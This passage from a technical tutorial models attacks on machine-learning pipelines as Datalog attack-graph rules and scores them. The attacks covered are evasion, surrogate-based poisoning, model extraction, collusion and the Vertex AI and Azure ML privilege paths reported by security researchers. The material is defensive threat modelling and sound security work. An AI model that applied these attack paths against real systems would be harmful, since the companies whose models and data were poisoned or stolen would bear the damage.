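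A better solution is to let influence through but record that it has become weaker. As an illustration, `influencesData` can take a fourth argument, which starts as `any` and changes to `accepted` at a validation step:

```
influencesData(P, Output, OutMachine, accepted) :-
    influencesData(P, Input, InMachine, Level),
    validationJob(Job, Input, InMachine, Output, OutMachine).
```

The other lineage rules pass the level on unchanged. An attack that depends on wildly abnormal records can then require `any`, while one that works with plausible records can accept either value. Bitton and colleagues' rules already grade access similarly, since their poisoning rule requires only `limited` write access to the training data. Finding out how much harm plausible records can do to this particular model still requires an experiment, and the result can be added to the threat model as a fact.

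An attacker who can change the validator's thresholds could restore the level to `any`, and the analyst would need another rule to model that.

### A model fine-tuned from a third party's weights

Instead of training a model from scratch, a company may download an existing model's parameters, called weights, and fine-tune them by continuing the training on its own data. Bitton and colleagues' `model` predicate takes only one algorithm and one training dataset, so it records the company's data but not what the original developer used. Their `publicModel` predicate states only that anyone can obtain a model, which helps determine what the attacker knows. An analyst applying the lineage rule would therefore find no influence from the weights, however untrustworthy their source.

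Another illustrative rule adds the connection:

```
influencesModel(P, Pipeline, Model) :-
    fineTunedFrom(Pipeline, Model, Weights, Source),
    accessFile(P, Source, write, Weights).
```

The rule is easy to write, but the company rarely knows who can change files at the publisher. If the analyst enters nothing, the engine runs as if no attacker can. The analyst learns more by adding a hypothetical fact that an attacker controls the weights, then running the engine to see which of the company's models depend on them. Digital signatures help only partly. In Soeiro and colleagues' rules, an attacker who steals the signing key can make malicious software pass as genuine, and a valid signature cannot show that the publisher's own training data were clean.

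A downloaded model can also contain ordinary code. *ModeLeak*, a 2024 report by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a test on Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running models. The researchers exported a harmless model, replaced its container image with one that gave them a remote command line, then imported and deployed the result. They could then act as the account that ran the prediction service. The account's read-only access was enough to copy every other model deployed in the project, including the fine-tuned parts of language models. In a real attack, a data scientist would download such a model from a public repository without knowing what it contained.

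Influencing a model's answers and executing code on its server are different capabilities, so the analyst needs a separate rule for code execution. The rule's head would be `execCode`, and its preconditions would be that the attacker supplied the package and that the company deployed it.

A company that trains its own weights can still have this problem. In 2026, Unit 42 found that Google's software development kit for Vertex AI uploaded models to a storage bucket with a predictable name and did not check who owned it. An attacker who had already created a bucket with that name would receive the model and had a brief chance to replace it with a malicious one before deployment. According to The Hacker News (2026), Google added a random string to the name on March 31 and completed the fix on April 15 with an ownership check. The logical model therefore needs a fact that states each bucket's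 owner, in addition to its name.

### Cloud roles that can read more than their users

On a company's own network, an attacker's access depends mainly on machines and the accounts on them. A managed cloud service often runs under its own identity, which Google calls a service agent. The agent may be able to open data that the person who started the job cannot.

Unit 42 documented such a case in the same report on Vertex AI. A user with only the `aiplatform.customJobs.create` permission could submit a training job that ran the user's own code. The job ran under an identity called the Custom Code Service Agent, and the code could obtain that agent's credentials from the machine it ran on. In the researchers' test, the agent could read and write every storage bucket in the project and access every table in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse.

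A few facts and one rule can express this path. They are again an illustration, with `createJob` for the permission and a bucket in place of a machine:

```
hasPermission(user, createJob).
runsAs(createJob, customCodeAgent).
accessFile(customCodeAgent, bucket, read, records).
accessFile(customCodeAgent, bucket, write, records).

accessFile(P, Place, Level, Data) :-
    hasPermission(P, Action),
    runsAs(Action, Agent),
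    accessFile(Agent, Place, Level, Data).
```

No fact gives the user access to `records`, but the engine derives both read and write access. Because the conclusion is an ordinary `accessFile` fact, the lineage rules need no change. If the company keeps its raw data in that bucket, a user who is only allowed to submit jobs can influence every model that the project regularly retrains on that data.

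Unit 42 reports that Google has implemented fixes for these specific issues. An analyst should then remove whichever fact no longer holds, either the `runsAs` link or the agent's excessive access, but keep the rule above. With one more `hasPermission` fact and one more `runsAs` fact, the same rule covers another path to the same service agent. Shparaga and Hasson (2026), in *Double Agent*, reached the agent through Ray on Vertex AI, a feature for running large computations on a cluster. A user with the read-only Viewer role could open a command line on the cluster's main machine with full administrator rights and take the agent's credentials. Google told them that the service was "working as intended", although it passed their report to the product team.

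Shparaga and Hasson's test also shows why an analyst should not simply copy a role's permissions into the facts. The agent's role included permission to obtain credentials for other accounts, but the token the researchers extracted had a narrower scope, which blocked those operations while still allowing reading and writing in storage and BigQuery. Facts taken from the role alone would have produced a false path to the other accounts. Better documentation can help, and after further research by Unit 42 on Vertex AI's default permissions, Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts the platform uses and how.

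Microsoft's cloud had a related problem, in which write access allowed code execution. Orca Security tested Azure Machine Learning with an account that could read and write only the service's storage. The researchers overwrote a script there, and the next scheduled job ran it under the compute machine's identity. A sign-on setting that was active by default also let the script act as the person who had created the machine. In the test, this person owned the whole subscription, and the researchers used those rights to make their restricted account an owner too.

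MulVAL already has a rule by which an attacker who can modify a user's files gains that user's privileges, as Ou and colleagues describe it. On Azure, the attacker gained the privileges of whoever *ran* the script, so the analyst needs a slightly different rule:

```
execCode(P, Machine, Identity) :-
    accessFile(P, Storage, write, Script),
    runsScript(Job, Script, Storage, Machine, Identity).
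```

Microsoft considered the behaviour intentional because it regarded access to the storage as equivalent to access to the computing machine, but it changed the service so that jobs run from a saved snapshot of the code. For jobs that already have a snapshot, this makes the `runsScript` fact false, and the path disappears without any change to the rule. But when someone updates or re-registers a component, the service picks up the current script from storage, including any changes an attacker has made. An analyst who deletes the fact should add another for the update process, or the engine will miss that path.

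## Describing attacker knowledge and attacks on models as rules

Many attacks on models depend on what the attacker knows as well as on access to a file or service, and an attacker can learn a lot without connecting to the target. If a company's prediction service runs an unmodified model from a public repository, anyone can download the same model and study it. Bitton and colleagues therefore use separate predicates for access and knowledge. The eight experts they surveyed judged that knowledge of a model or its data is easier to obtain than access.

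### Levels of knowledge

The paper distinguishes eight levels:

| Level | What the attacker knows |
|---|---|
| Task | What the model is for, and the general type of its inputs and outputs |
| Data property | Statistical properties of the training data |
| Raw data | The exact source data, but not how the company turned them into features |
| Training data | Some or all of the training data, including the exact feature transformations |
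| Algorithm | The learning algorithm, but not its settings |
| Hyperparameter | The algorithm and its settings, such as the network architecture and learning rate |
| Model | The exact model in use |
| Perfect | The whole pipeline, including the training data, algorithm, settings and model |

These levels don't form a single ladder, because someone can know the training data and not the algorithm, or the reverse. But some levels include others. Anyone who knows the algorithm's settings also knows the algorithm, which is obvious to a person but which the engine can only derive from a rule:

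```
algorithmKnowledge(P, Pipeline, Model) :-
    hyperparameterKnowledge(P, Pipeline, Model).
```

The paper prints no rules of this kind. Without them, an attacker who knows more than an attack requires could fail its preconditions.

It does print two rules for deriving model knowledge. With the variable names used here, they are:

```
modelKnowledge(P, Pipeline, Model) :-
    malicious(P),
    model(Pipeline, Algorithm, Model, Machine, Data, DataMachine),
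    modelAccess(P, Pipeline, Model, Level).

modelKnowledge(P, Pipeline, Model) :-
    malicious(P),
    model(Pipeline, Algorithm, Model, Machine, Data, DataMachine),
    publicModel(Model).
```

The first rule covers an attacker who has access to the model file. It accepts any value of `Level`, which is too broad because an attacker who can only overwrite the file learns nothing about the model. The precondition should specify `read`.

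The second rule requires no access. As a cautious simplification, it also leaves out the work of finding out which public model the company uses. The analyst should enter `publicModel` only if the deployed file itself is public. If the company fine-tuned public weights on its own data, outsiders know the original weights but not the fine-tuned ones, so entering `publicModel` would produce false attack paths.

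### Possessing information and reasoning about knowledge

The fact `modelKnowledge(attacker, scoring, scorer)` records that the attacker has certain information. It is not part of an epistemic logic, a formal system for reasoning about what agents know. An epistemic logic has an operator K that applies to whole statements, so K_a φ means "agent a knows that φ". Since φ can itself contain K, K_d K_a φ means that a defender d knows that an attacker a knows that φ.

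Soeiro and colleagues note that MulVAL's predicates take only constants and variables as arguments. One fact therefore can't be an argument of another, so MulVAL can't express nested knowledge directly. An analyst could invent a predicate such as `awareOfTheft(company, attacker, scorer)`, but would have to write a rule for every consequence.

This is usually a small loss when the aim is to find attack paths, because a stolen model is just as useful for preparing an attack whether or not the company knows about the theft, at least until the company reacts. The loss is greater when the analysis focuses on that reaction, for example when a company replaces a model as soon as it discovers the theft.

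The closed-world assumption causes more trouble in practice because it treats any missing fact as false. An analyst who is unsure whether attackers know the learning algorithm should therefore enter that knowledge as a hypothetical fact.

An attacker's knowledge also goes out of date. If an attacker steals a copy of `scorer` in the morning and a new version is in service by the afternoon, the copy no longer matches it, but the derived fact that the attacker knows `scorer` stays true.

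### Evasion using only the model's decisions

Bitton and colleagues write one rule for each attack technique. Their rule for evading a model that returns only its decision has five preconditions:

```
evasionAttack(P, Pipeline, Model, tampering) :-
    malicious(P),
    model(Pipeline, Algorithm, Model, Machine, Data, DataMachine),
    vulModel(Pipeline, Algorithm, Model, Machine, evasionVulnerability),
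    queryAccess(P, Pipeline, Model, decision, full),
    taskKnowledge(P, Pipeline, Model, Level).
```

The version in the paper spells the pipeline variable differently in the head and the body. Datalog would treat the two spellings as separate variables, and its safety condition forbids a variable that appears only in the head. The listing above corrects this.

`malicious(P)` restricts the rule to attackers, but an analyst who wants to know what any dissatisfied customer could do can drop it.

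The `model` precondition checks that the model exists and links its name to an algorithm and a machine. It does little to restrict the attack, because the next precondition contains the same four names. It mainly prevents a leftover vulnerability fact from producing an attack on a model the company no longer runs.

`vulModel` states that this copy of the model is open to evasion. It is the least certain of the five preconditions.

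The rule requires `queryAccess` because the attacker learns from the model's answers. HopSkipJump, the paper's example of such an attack, submits many slightly altered inputs and observes which ones change the decision. From these results it estimates the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input brings it closest to a different decision. The paper's rule for deriving query access omits the fifth argument, `full`, so the analyst has to add it. The paper doesn't define `full` and `limited`, but its descriptions of attacks suggest that they refer to the number of queries. An analyst could relax the precondition to `limited` for attackers who prepare the input on their own model, but someone still has to submit the finished input.

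`taskKnowledge` means that the attacker knows what the service does, for example that it looks for fraudulent payments. Any level of this knowledge is enough, since `Level` appears nowhere else in the rule. Most companies advertise what their services do, and anyone with query access can often work it out, so the analyst could derive task knowledge from query access. If the analyst forgets to enter task knowledge, the engine will find no evasion attack, however exposed the service is.

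The rule has no precondition about which parts of the input the attacker controls. A fraudster can choose the amount and hour of a card payment, but not the cardholder's history.

### Poisoning prepared on a surrogate model

A second rule with the same head describes poisoning a model to make it misjudge a chosen input. The attacker trains a surrogate, a model for the same task, on data that resemble the company's. The attacker then uses the surrogate to find training examples that would cause the desired error, and inserts them into the real training set. The attack relies on transferability, the tendency of adversarial examples made for one model to work on others trained for the same task, even with different algorithms or data.

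```
evasionAttack(P, Pipeline, Model, tampering) :-
    malicious(P),
    model(Pipeline, Algorithm, Model, Machine, Data, DataMachine),
    vulModel(Pipeline, Algorithm, Model, Machine, transferabilityVulnerability),
    taskKnowledge(P, Pipeline, Model, full),
    surrogateDataAccess(P, Pipeline, Model, full),
    vulModel(Pipeline, Algorithm, Model, Machine, poisoningVulnerability),
    trainingDataAccess(P, Pipeline, Model, Data, write, limited),
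    labeledDataAccess(P, Pipeline, Model, Labels, write, limited),
    modelRetrainedContinuously(Pipeline, Model),
    queryAccess(P, Pipeline, Model, decision, limited).
```

The first two preconditions do the same work as before, except that `model` now also identifies the training data. The other eight are specific to this attack:

| Precondition | Why it is there | When an analyst could relax it |
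|---|---|---|
| Transferability vulnerability | Examples prepared on the surrogate must also work on the real model | The attacker has the real model and can prepare them on that |
| Full task knowledge | The surrogate must learn the same task | Rarely, but public information often satisfies it |
| Surrogate data | The surrogate needs realistic training data | The attacker can read the real training data |
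| Poisoning vulnerability | A few altered examples must be enough to change the model's behaviour | Only after a test |
| Write access to training data | The examples must get into the training set | The attacker can influence the data further upstream |
| Write access to labels | The examples need the labels that the attacker chose | The attack works with correct labels, as "clean-label" poisoning does |
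| Continuous retraining | A model that never trains again can't learn from the examples | One more training run is due |
| Limited query access | The attacker must submit the input that the poisoned model will misjudge | Somebody else will submit it |

Bitton and colleagues also list query access as a requirement for indiscriminate poisoning, which aims to make a model fail in general. This requirement seems unnecessary, because ordinary customers will send the queries.

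One more illustrative rule connects the precondition on training data to the lineage rules, so that it also covers an attacker who can only plant records upstream:

```
trainingDataAccess(P, Pipeline, Model, Data, write, limited) :-
    influencesData(P, Data, Machine),
    trainingData(Pipeline, Model, Data, Machine).
```

The modeller also needs to consider how data is labelled. If a company labels every undisputed payment as legitimate, an attacker can get a payment labelled that way by making it with their own card and not disputing it.

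The values `full` and `limited` create a trap, because the engine compares constants literally. An attacker with `full` query access doesn't satisfy a precondition that asks for `limited` access, although the attacker has more than enough. The analyst needs a rule that derives the lesser capability from the greater:

```
queryAccess(P, Pipeline, Model, Type, limited) :-
    queryAccess(P, Pipeline, Model, Type, full).
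```

A service that returns scores raises the same problem, since anyone who sees the scores can usually tell what the decision is.

### What it means to have an evasion vulnerability

The predicate `vulModel` resembles MulVAL's `vulExists`, but it describes a property that models have to varying degrees rather than a catalogued defect that a patch can remove. Bitton and colleagues define a model's vulnerability as an inherent ability to manipulate its input systematically. Almost every classifier is vulnerable in that sense, so a fact based on that definition would give the analyst almost no information.

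A more useful definition is based on an attack's measured success rate. Let s(C, q) be the share of correctly classified test inputs for which a given attack finds a misclassified variant, using only changes in the set C and at most q queries per input. The analyst asserts the fact if s(C, q) is at least some threshold τ.

Suppose the company tests `scorer` on 1,000 fraudulent payments that it normally catches. The attack may change only the amount, the hour and the merchant, and may use up to 500 queries per payment. If 180 altered payments get through, the success rate s is 18%. The same model therefore has an evasion vulnerability if the threshold τ is 10%, but not if it is 25%.

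The threshold should reflect the harm that one success can do. A fraudster who makes ten such attempts, each with an independent 18% chance of success, has a 1 − 0.82¹⁰ ≈ 86% chance of getting at least one payment through. For a malware detector that guards a whole network, one success may be enough for the attacker, so τ should be very low.

Bitton and colleagues name several toolkits that can run the attacks, including CleverHans, Foolbox and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, but criticise them for not accounting for how a company has deployed its model. A toolkit alone is therefore not a complete risk assessment, but it can supply the measurement that `vulModel` lacks, while the other facts describe the deployment.

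The measurement supports the fact only if the test matches the rule. An attack that reads the model's parameters cannot justify a precondition in a rule for attackers who see only decisions. The test should also go through the real prediction service, with its input checks, and allow only changes that an attacker could make. The other two vulnerabilities need different tests. For transferability, the company can train a surrogate on outside data and count how many examples made for it also fool the real model. For poisoning, it can add altered examples to a copy of the training data, retrain, and check whether the chosen input now gets the wrong answer.

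A successful test is good evidence for the fact, but a failed test is weaker evidence against it because another attack might succeed. The result also applies only to the model version tested, so a company that retrains every hour would have to repeat a short test often and a thorough one occasionally.

A single yes-or-no fact also omits the conditions of the test. The analyst can record some of them by adding arguments for the attack, the permitted changes and the query limit. Bitton and colleagues keep the yes-or-no fact and handle grading separately, with a score they calculate from the finished graph.

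### From queries to a white-box attack

Attacks on models can form chains in which one attack provides the knowledge that another requires. The usual terms for the attacker's level of knowledge are white-box, grey-box and black-box. Pauling, Gimson and colleagues (2022), in *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures*, describe a white-box attacker as having full knowledge of the target model and a black-box attacker as only able to query it. A grey-box attacker knows the model's basic architecture but not details such as its weights.

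The tutorial's simplest white-box attack, the fast gradient sign method, shows what that knowledge is for. It computes an altered input x* from an original input x:

x* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(w, x, y))

Here w stands for the model's parameters, y for the correct answer and J for the loss, a measure of the model's error. The gradient ∇ₓ J measures how the loss changes with each part of the input, and the attacker moves every part by a small amount ε in the direction that increases the loss. Bitton and colleagues say that such attacks assume perfect knowledge of the pipeline, but the formula requires less than that, since the attacker needs the parameters and architecture but not the training data.

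Three illustrative rules can turn query access into a white-box attack:

```
modelExtraction(P, Pipeline, Model) :-
    malicious(P),
    queryAccess(P, Pipeline, Model, decision, full),
    taskKnowledge(P, Pipeline, Model, Level),
    vulModel(Pipeline, Algorithm, Model, Machine, extractionVulnerability).

modelKnowledge(P, Pipeline, Model) :-
    modelExtraction(P, Pipeline, Model).

evasionAttack(P, Pipeline, Model, tampering) :-
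    modelKnowledge(P, Pipeline, Model),
    vulModel(Pipeline, Algorithm, Model, Machine, evasionVulnerability),
    queryAccess(P, Pipeline, Model, decision, limited).
```

Suppose the attacker has full query access and task knowledge, and `scorer` has both vulnerabilities. The engine derives the extraction in the first round, model knowledge in the second and the evasion attack in the third. The rule for decision-only evasion already produced the same `evasionAttack` fact in the first round, so the third round adds a second rule node to the graph but no new fact. Blocking the direct attack is therefore not enough to prevent evasion. If the company detected long runs of nearly identical queries, for instance, an attacker might still extract the model with varied, ordinary-looking queries and then need only a few more for the evasion.

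The second rule is too strong, however, because model knowledge means knowing the exact model, while extraction often produces only an imitation. In *SoK: Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines*, Duddu, He and colleagues (2026) measured how closely such imitations match the target model. They trained image classifiers on half of the training images in two standard collections and used images from the other half as queries. This setup favours the attacker, who would rarely have data so similar to the target's training data.

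| Queries | Agreement with target, 10 classes | Agreement with target, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 78.5% | 54.8% |
| 25,000 | 89.6% | 66.6% |

Even with 25,000 queries, the copy's predictions differed from the original's on about one in ten test images from the easier collection and one in three from the harder one. Gradients computed on the copy may still be useful for attacking the original, but the attack then relies on transferability. A more accurate chain would derive a new predicate, such as `hasSurrogate`, instead of `modelKnowledge`, and would require `transferabilityVulnerability` in its final rule.

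### Attackers who work together

Because these rules use the same variable `P` throughout, a single principal must hold every capability the attack requires. Suppose an annotator paid by the company can write to the training set and its labels. An outsider can query the service, knows the task and has collected similar data. Both are malicious, but neither satisfies the poisoning rule alone. The engine therefore misses an attack that the two could carry out together.

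Duddu and colleagues define collusion as explicit coordination in which attackers use the results of one attack to improve another. For example, an attacker looking for an evasive input may send thousands of queries and discard nearly all the answers. Another attacker who wants to copy the model could buy those answers or share the cost of the queries.

Their threat model describes each attacker by seven sets:

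| Part | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Objective | Nine kinds of harm, including evasion, poisoning, membership inference and model extraction |
| Role | Data owner, data provider, code provider, model provider, model trainer, model owner, service provider or client |
| Capability | Honest but curious (follows the procedure but uses everything visible), or malicious (can depart from it) |
| Optimisation | Adapts later queries to earlier answers, or doesn't |
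| Knowledge of the model | No access, black-box, grey-box or white-box; black-box and grey-box attackers may see the label only, the top scores or all scores |
| Interaction | No queries, one, a fixed number or an unlimited number |
| Knowledge of the data | No access to training data, or a dataset with no, partial or full overlap with it; with or without the correct answers for evaluating the attack |

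This is more detailed than Bitton and colleagues' predicates in several places. It separates a limit of one query from a limit of many. It also includes the honest-but-curious service provider, who follows procedure and so doesn't fit easily under `malicious`. The roles help an analyst remember people who never touch the company's network, such as someone who wrote a training library.

For the annotator and the outsider, the missing step is a rule for sharing access:

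```
trainingDataAccess(Q, Pipeline, Model, Data, Level, Amount) :-
    sharesWith(P, Q),
    trainingDataAccess(P, Pipeline, Model, Data, Level, Amount).
```

The outsider satisfies the poisoning rule given the fact `sharesWith(annotator, outsider)` and a second rule of the same form for `labeledDataAccess`. The derived fact means that the outsider can get the annotator to change the data, not that the outsider gains a login to the feature store.

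Knowledge can pass between principals in the same way:

```
modelKnowledge(Q, Pipeline, Model) :-
    sharesWith(P, Q),
    modelKnowledge(P, Pipeline, Model).
```

A Datalog variable can't stand for a predicate name, so every capability that attackers might share needs its own rule. The predicate `sharesWith` works in one direction, which suits a seller and a buyer. Scanners can't detect who is colluding, so a cautious analyst could assume that all malicious principals share everything. Treating them as a single attacker with all their capabilities would then identify the same reachable goals with fewer rules, but would no longer show which principal contributed each capability.

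Query counts are harder to handle. Two colluding customers with 1,000 queries each have 2,000 between them, while two people who share one account still have 1,000. The sharing rules cannot add allowances together because they only copy the value `limited` from one principal to another.

Duddu and colleagues' experiments suggest that combining attacks can help a great deal. In one, the attacker used shadow models, trained to imitate the target, to tell whether a sensitive attribute made up 45% or 55% of the target's training data. On a collection of celebrity photographs, the attacker was right 70% of the time with shadow models built without querying the target, and at least 98% of the time with shadow models extracted from it. The 70% figure varied widely across five runs, but accuracy on a second collection of faces rose similarly, from 55% to over 90%. The gain came from combining extraction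 with the second attack, and one person could have carried out both. This supports a rule that makes an extracted model available to later attacks. Collusion matters if different people carry out the two attacks. Duddu and colleagues note that extraction is unnecessary if the second attacker already has white-box access.

Some attacks make others less effective. On the harder image collection, poisoning the target at the lowest rate tested cut the extracted copy's agreement with it from 66.6% to 40.1%, with 25,000 queries in both cases. Poisoning also cut the target's own accuracy from 62% to 34%, so the target was less worth copying. Under the monotonicity assumption, a graph would show both attacks as available but not that poisoning had made extraction less effective. An analyst can compare the two cases by running the engine once for the clean model and once for the poisoned one, with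 a new test of `extractionVulnerability` for each. Duddu and colleagues tested only five combinations and describe their method for predicting the others as heuristic, so for most pairs of attacks the analyst will have to run that test without knowing what result to expect.

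## Two attack paths worked through and scored

The rules for direct evasion and for poisoning prepared on a surrogate model both conclude `evasionAttack`, meaning that the target model gives a wrong output for an input the attacker has chosen. To keep their demonstration readable, Bitton and colleagues gave the engine only these two techniques for attacking the example company's model, and it found two main attack paths, one for each. Covering theft of the model or its data as well would reveal more paths.

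The facts about the network and the pipeline stay as they were. The analyst adds what the attacker knows and possesses, how the model is vulnerable, and a flaw in the feature store's database:

```
malicious(attacker).
taskKnowledge(attacker, scoring, scorer, full).
surrogateDataAccess(attacker, scoring, scorer, full).
vulModel(scoring, trainScript, scorer, predictionService, evasionVulnerability).
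vulModel(scoring, trainScript, scorer, predictionService, transferabilityVulnerability).
vulModel(scoring, trainScript, scorer, predictionService, poisoningVulnerability).
modelRetrainedContinuously(scoring, scorer).
vulExists(featureStore, sqlInjection, database, remoteExploit, dataTampering).
storedIn(trainingSet, database, featureStore).
storedIn(labels, database, featureStore).
```

The predicate `storedIn` is illustrative, and so is the assumption that the labels are in the same database as the training set.

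### Direct evasion through the prediction service

| Round | New derived fact | What produces it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `netAccess(attacker, predictionService, tcp, 8080)` | The attacker is on the internet, and firewall 1 allows connections to port 8080 |
| 2 | `queryAccess(attacker, scoring, scorer, decision, full)` | The attacker can reach the port on which the service answers queries |
| 3 | `evasionAttack(attacker, scoring, scorer, tampering)` | The attacker has query access and task knowledge, and the model has an evasion vulnerability |

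A fraudster poses as a customer and tries variants of a payment until the model accepts one. This attack path involves no conventional software flaw, so a vulnerability scanner would not detect it.

### Poisoning through the web server and the feature store

The first analysis of this network ended with an attacker who could reach the feature store from the web server but had no flaw to exploit there. The newly added flaw is an SQL injection, which lets an attacker slip commands to the database into an ordinary request. It gives the attacker control over data, not over the machine, so the earlier rule for remote exploits doesn't cover it. An illustrative rule does:

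```
accessFile(P, Machine, write, Data) :-
    netAccess(P, Machine, Protocol, Port),
    networkService(Machine, Program, Protocol, Port, Account),
    vulExists(Machine, Flaw, Program, remoteExploit, dataTampering),
    storedIn(Data, Program, Machine).
```

The engine can now derive the whole path:

| Round | New derived fact | What produces it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `netAccess(attacker, webServer, tcp, 80)` | Firewall 1 allows connections to port 80 |
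| 2 | `execCode(attacker, webServer, apache)` | `httpd` listens on that port and has a flaw |
| 3 | `netAccess(attacker, featureStore, tcp, 3306)` | Firewall 2 lets the web server connect |
| 4 | `accessFile(attacker, featureStore, write, trainingSet)` | The SQL injection |
| 5 | `influencesData(attacker, trainingSet, featureStore)` | Write access to the file |
| 6 | `trainingDataAccess(attacker, scoring, scorer, trainingSet, write, limited)` | `scorer` learns from this data |
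| 7 | No new fact, but a second cause of `evasionAttack` | The poisoning rule |

The labels go through rounds 4 to 6 in the same way, with a matching rule for `labeledDataAccess`. Round 7 adds no new fact because direct evasion already produced `evasionAttack` in round 3. It does add a rule node, so the goal now has two causes.

The attack takes effect after the next hourly training run, when the attacker submits the payment that the poisoned model will misjudge. Bitton and colleagues describe this path in five phases, from reaching the web server to poisoning the model, and do not list submitting the payment as a phase. But the poisoning rule requires query access, which the attacker gains in the first two rounds of the direct evasion path. The attacker therefore needs access to the prediction service as well as the web server.

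### Which facts each path depends on

Along each path, every derived fact before the goal has only one cause. Removing any primitive fact on a path therefore breaks that path. What differs is the price of removing it:

| Fact removed | Direct evasion | Poisoning | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet may reach port 8080 of the prediction service | Broken | Broken | Customers lose the service |
| Model has an evasion vulnerability | Broken | Remains | The company needs a more robust model, which may not be available |
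| Web server has a flaw | Remains | Broken | A patch |
| Web server may reach the feature store | Remains | Broken | The website loses whatever it used the store for |
| Feature store has an SQL injection flaw | Remains | Broken | A repair to the database software |
| Company retrains the model continuously | Remains | Broken | The model falls behind changes in the data |

For direct evasion, the evasion vulnerability is the natural fact to remove, since the only other candidates are the service's availability to customers and the attacker's knowledge of what it does. For poisoning, the firewall rule that allows traffic between the web server and the feature store looks like the best choice. Removing it also protects the store if someone later finds another flaw in the web server.

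Only one change in the table breaks both attack paths, and no company would accept the trade-off. Protecting the model therefore takes at least two changes, and the scoring system is meant to help decide which to make first.

### Severity weights from eight experts

Security teams commonly rate software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw a severity from 0 to 10. Bitton and colleagues built a counterpart for attacks on models. They had eight experts in machine-learning security and cybersecurity compare attributes of attacks two at a time. In one comparison, the experts judged whether surrogate data or sensor data is harder for an attacker to access, and by how much, on a nine-level scale.

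They turned the answers into weights with the analytic hierarchy process, a method for group decisions. It arranges the attributes in a hierarchy, and the experts compare only those in the same group. Comparing every pair of 20 attributes would take 190 questions, while splitting them into four groups of five takes 40, plus 6 to compare the groups.

In the standard form of the method, the answers for a group of n attributes fill a matrix A. The entry aᵢⱼ states how many times attribute i outweighs attribute j, and aⱼᵢ is 1/aᵢⱼ. The weights are the vector w that satisfies

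A · w = λ · w

where λ is the matrix's largest eigenvalue. If an expert judges X to be twice as important as Y, and Y three times as important as Z, then X should be six times as important as Z, and the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. An expert who answers "four times" to the last question has contradicted the other two answers, and λ rises above n. The consistency ratio compares (λ − n)/(n − 1) with its average value for random answers. Bitton and colleagues asked experts to revise their answers whenever the ratio exceeded 0.1.

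They measured agreement among the experts with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. The result was 0.75, above the 0.6 they use as the threshold for strong agreement. With eight experts, a W of 0.75 corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.71 between pairs. The experts evidently had similar views of what makes an attack severe, though those views could be mistaken.

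The printed weights for the attacker's access and knowledge add up to about 0.50, compared with 0.17 for the three kinds of impact. An attack that demands a lot from the attacker gets a lower severity score. Model extraction by queries therefore scores highest at 8.0, followed by decision-only evasion at 7.9. Targeted poisoning with a surrogate scores 6.3, and the version that requires perfect knowledge of the pipeline scores 5.6.

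### From likelihood to risk

These severity scores do not enter the risk calculation directly. Bitton and colleagues adapted that calculation from work on choosing countermeasures by Stan, Bitton and colleagues (2019), in *Heuristic Approach Towards Countermeasure Selection using Attack Graphs*, who objected that most such studies assessed risk in a limited way with CVSS. For a node a in the attack graph:

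Risk(a) = I(a) · LH(a)

I(a) is the impact of compromising whatever the node represents, and LH(a) is the likelihood that the attacker gets there. For a conventional flaw, LH(a) is the value that CVSS version 2 assigns to the attack's "access complexity", which is 0.35 for high complexity, 0.61 for medium and 0.71 for low. Bitton and colleagues leave out the other two exploitability metrics, which concern the attacker's position and the need to log in, because the graph already has nodes for those and including them would count the same obstacles twice.

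The likelihood assigned to a weakness in a model depends on how well the attack performs. The worked example uses 0.61 for medium performance, rounded to 0.6, and 0.35 for low performance. Every fact that isn't a vulnerability gets a likelihood of 1.

The remaining values follow from the graph. A rule node needs all its inputs, so its likelihood is their product:

LH(AND) = LH(a₁) · LH(a₂) · … · LH(aₙ)

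A derived fact needs only one of its causes. Adding the likelihoods would count the cases where two causes succeed together twice, so the method uses inclusion-exclusion, which subtracts the overlap. For two causes this gives

LH(OR) = LH(a₁) + LH(a₂) − LH(a₁) · LH(a₂)

and for any number it equals 1 minus the product of all the terms 1 − LH(aᵢ).

Direct evasion has one uncertain step, with medium performance, and an impact of 0.33, for tampering. Poisoning has three uncertain steps: the web server's flaw (0.71), the SQL injection (0.61) and the poisoning itself (0.35). Its impact is 0.66, for tampering and denial of service.

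| Path | Likelihood | Impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct evasion | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Poisoning | 0.71 × 0.61 × 0.35 ≈ 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.10 |

Bitton and colleagues conclude that the company should deal with direct evasion first. Poisoning has the greater impact, but the attacker has to exploit two more flaws before starting it.

Either path can achieve the goal, so its likelihood is 0.61 + 0.15 − 0.61 × 0.15 ≈ 0.67. Breaking the poisoning path lowers this only to 0.61, whereas breaking the direct path lowers it to 0.15. This would support ranking the direct path first if both repairs took equal effort, but the poisoning path is easier to break. It takes only a patch or a single firewall change, which a company could reasonably make the same day while it works on the direct path.

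### Testing the ranking

The preprint's formula for attacks on models contradicts its worked example. Equation 3, which should turn attack performance into a likelihood, gives 0.35 for high performance and 0.71 for low performance. An attack that rarely works would be twice as likely to succeed as one that usually does. This is probably a copying error, because the equation repeats the values for conventional flaws in the same order and keeps the label for a conventional flaw. Conventional flaws are scored by complexity, so that order makes sense for them because complicated attacks succeed less often.

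An analyst who programs the equation as printed gets a different ranking, with poisoning at 0.71 × 0.61 × 0.71 × 0.66 ≈ 0.203, just above direct evasion at 0.201. Bitton and colleagues describe the same scoring system in the abstract of the 2023 journal version but give none of its values there, so anyone reusing the formula should first compare it with the journal's full text.

The impact of 0.66 is doubtful too. The preprint's descriptions of the attacks list tampering as the only goal of targeted poisoning, which is the technique on this path. They add denial of service only for indiscriminate poisoning, which makes the model fail in general. The poisoning rule's conclusion also contains the constant `tampering` and nothing about denial of service. And since both paths end at the same goal node, the risk equation should give them the same impact. With 0.33 for both, the results are:

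| Impact of poisoning | Risk if low performance means 0.35 | Risk if low performance means 0.71 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 0.100 | 0.203 |
| 0.33 | 0.050 | 0.101 |

Direct evasion scores 0.201 in every case, so the order reverses only if the analyst keeps both the misprinted equation and the questionable impact. The published order is probably right by the method's own rules, but the two paths' scores could differ by a factor of two or four.

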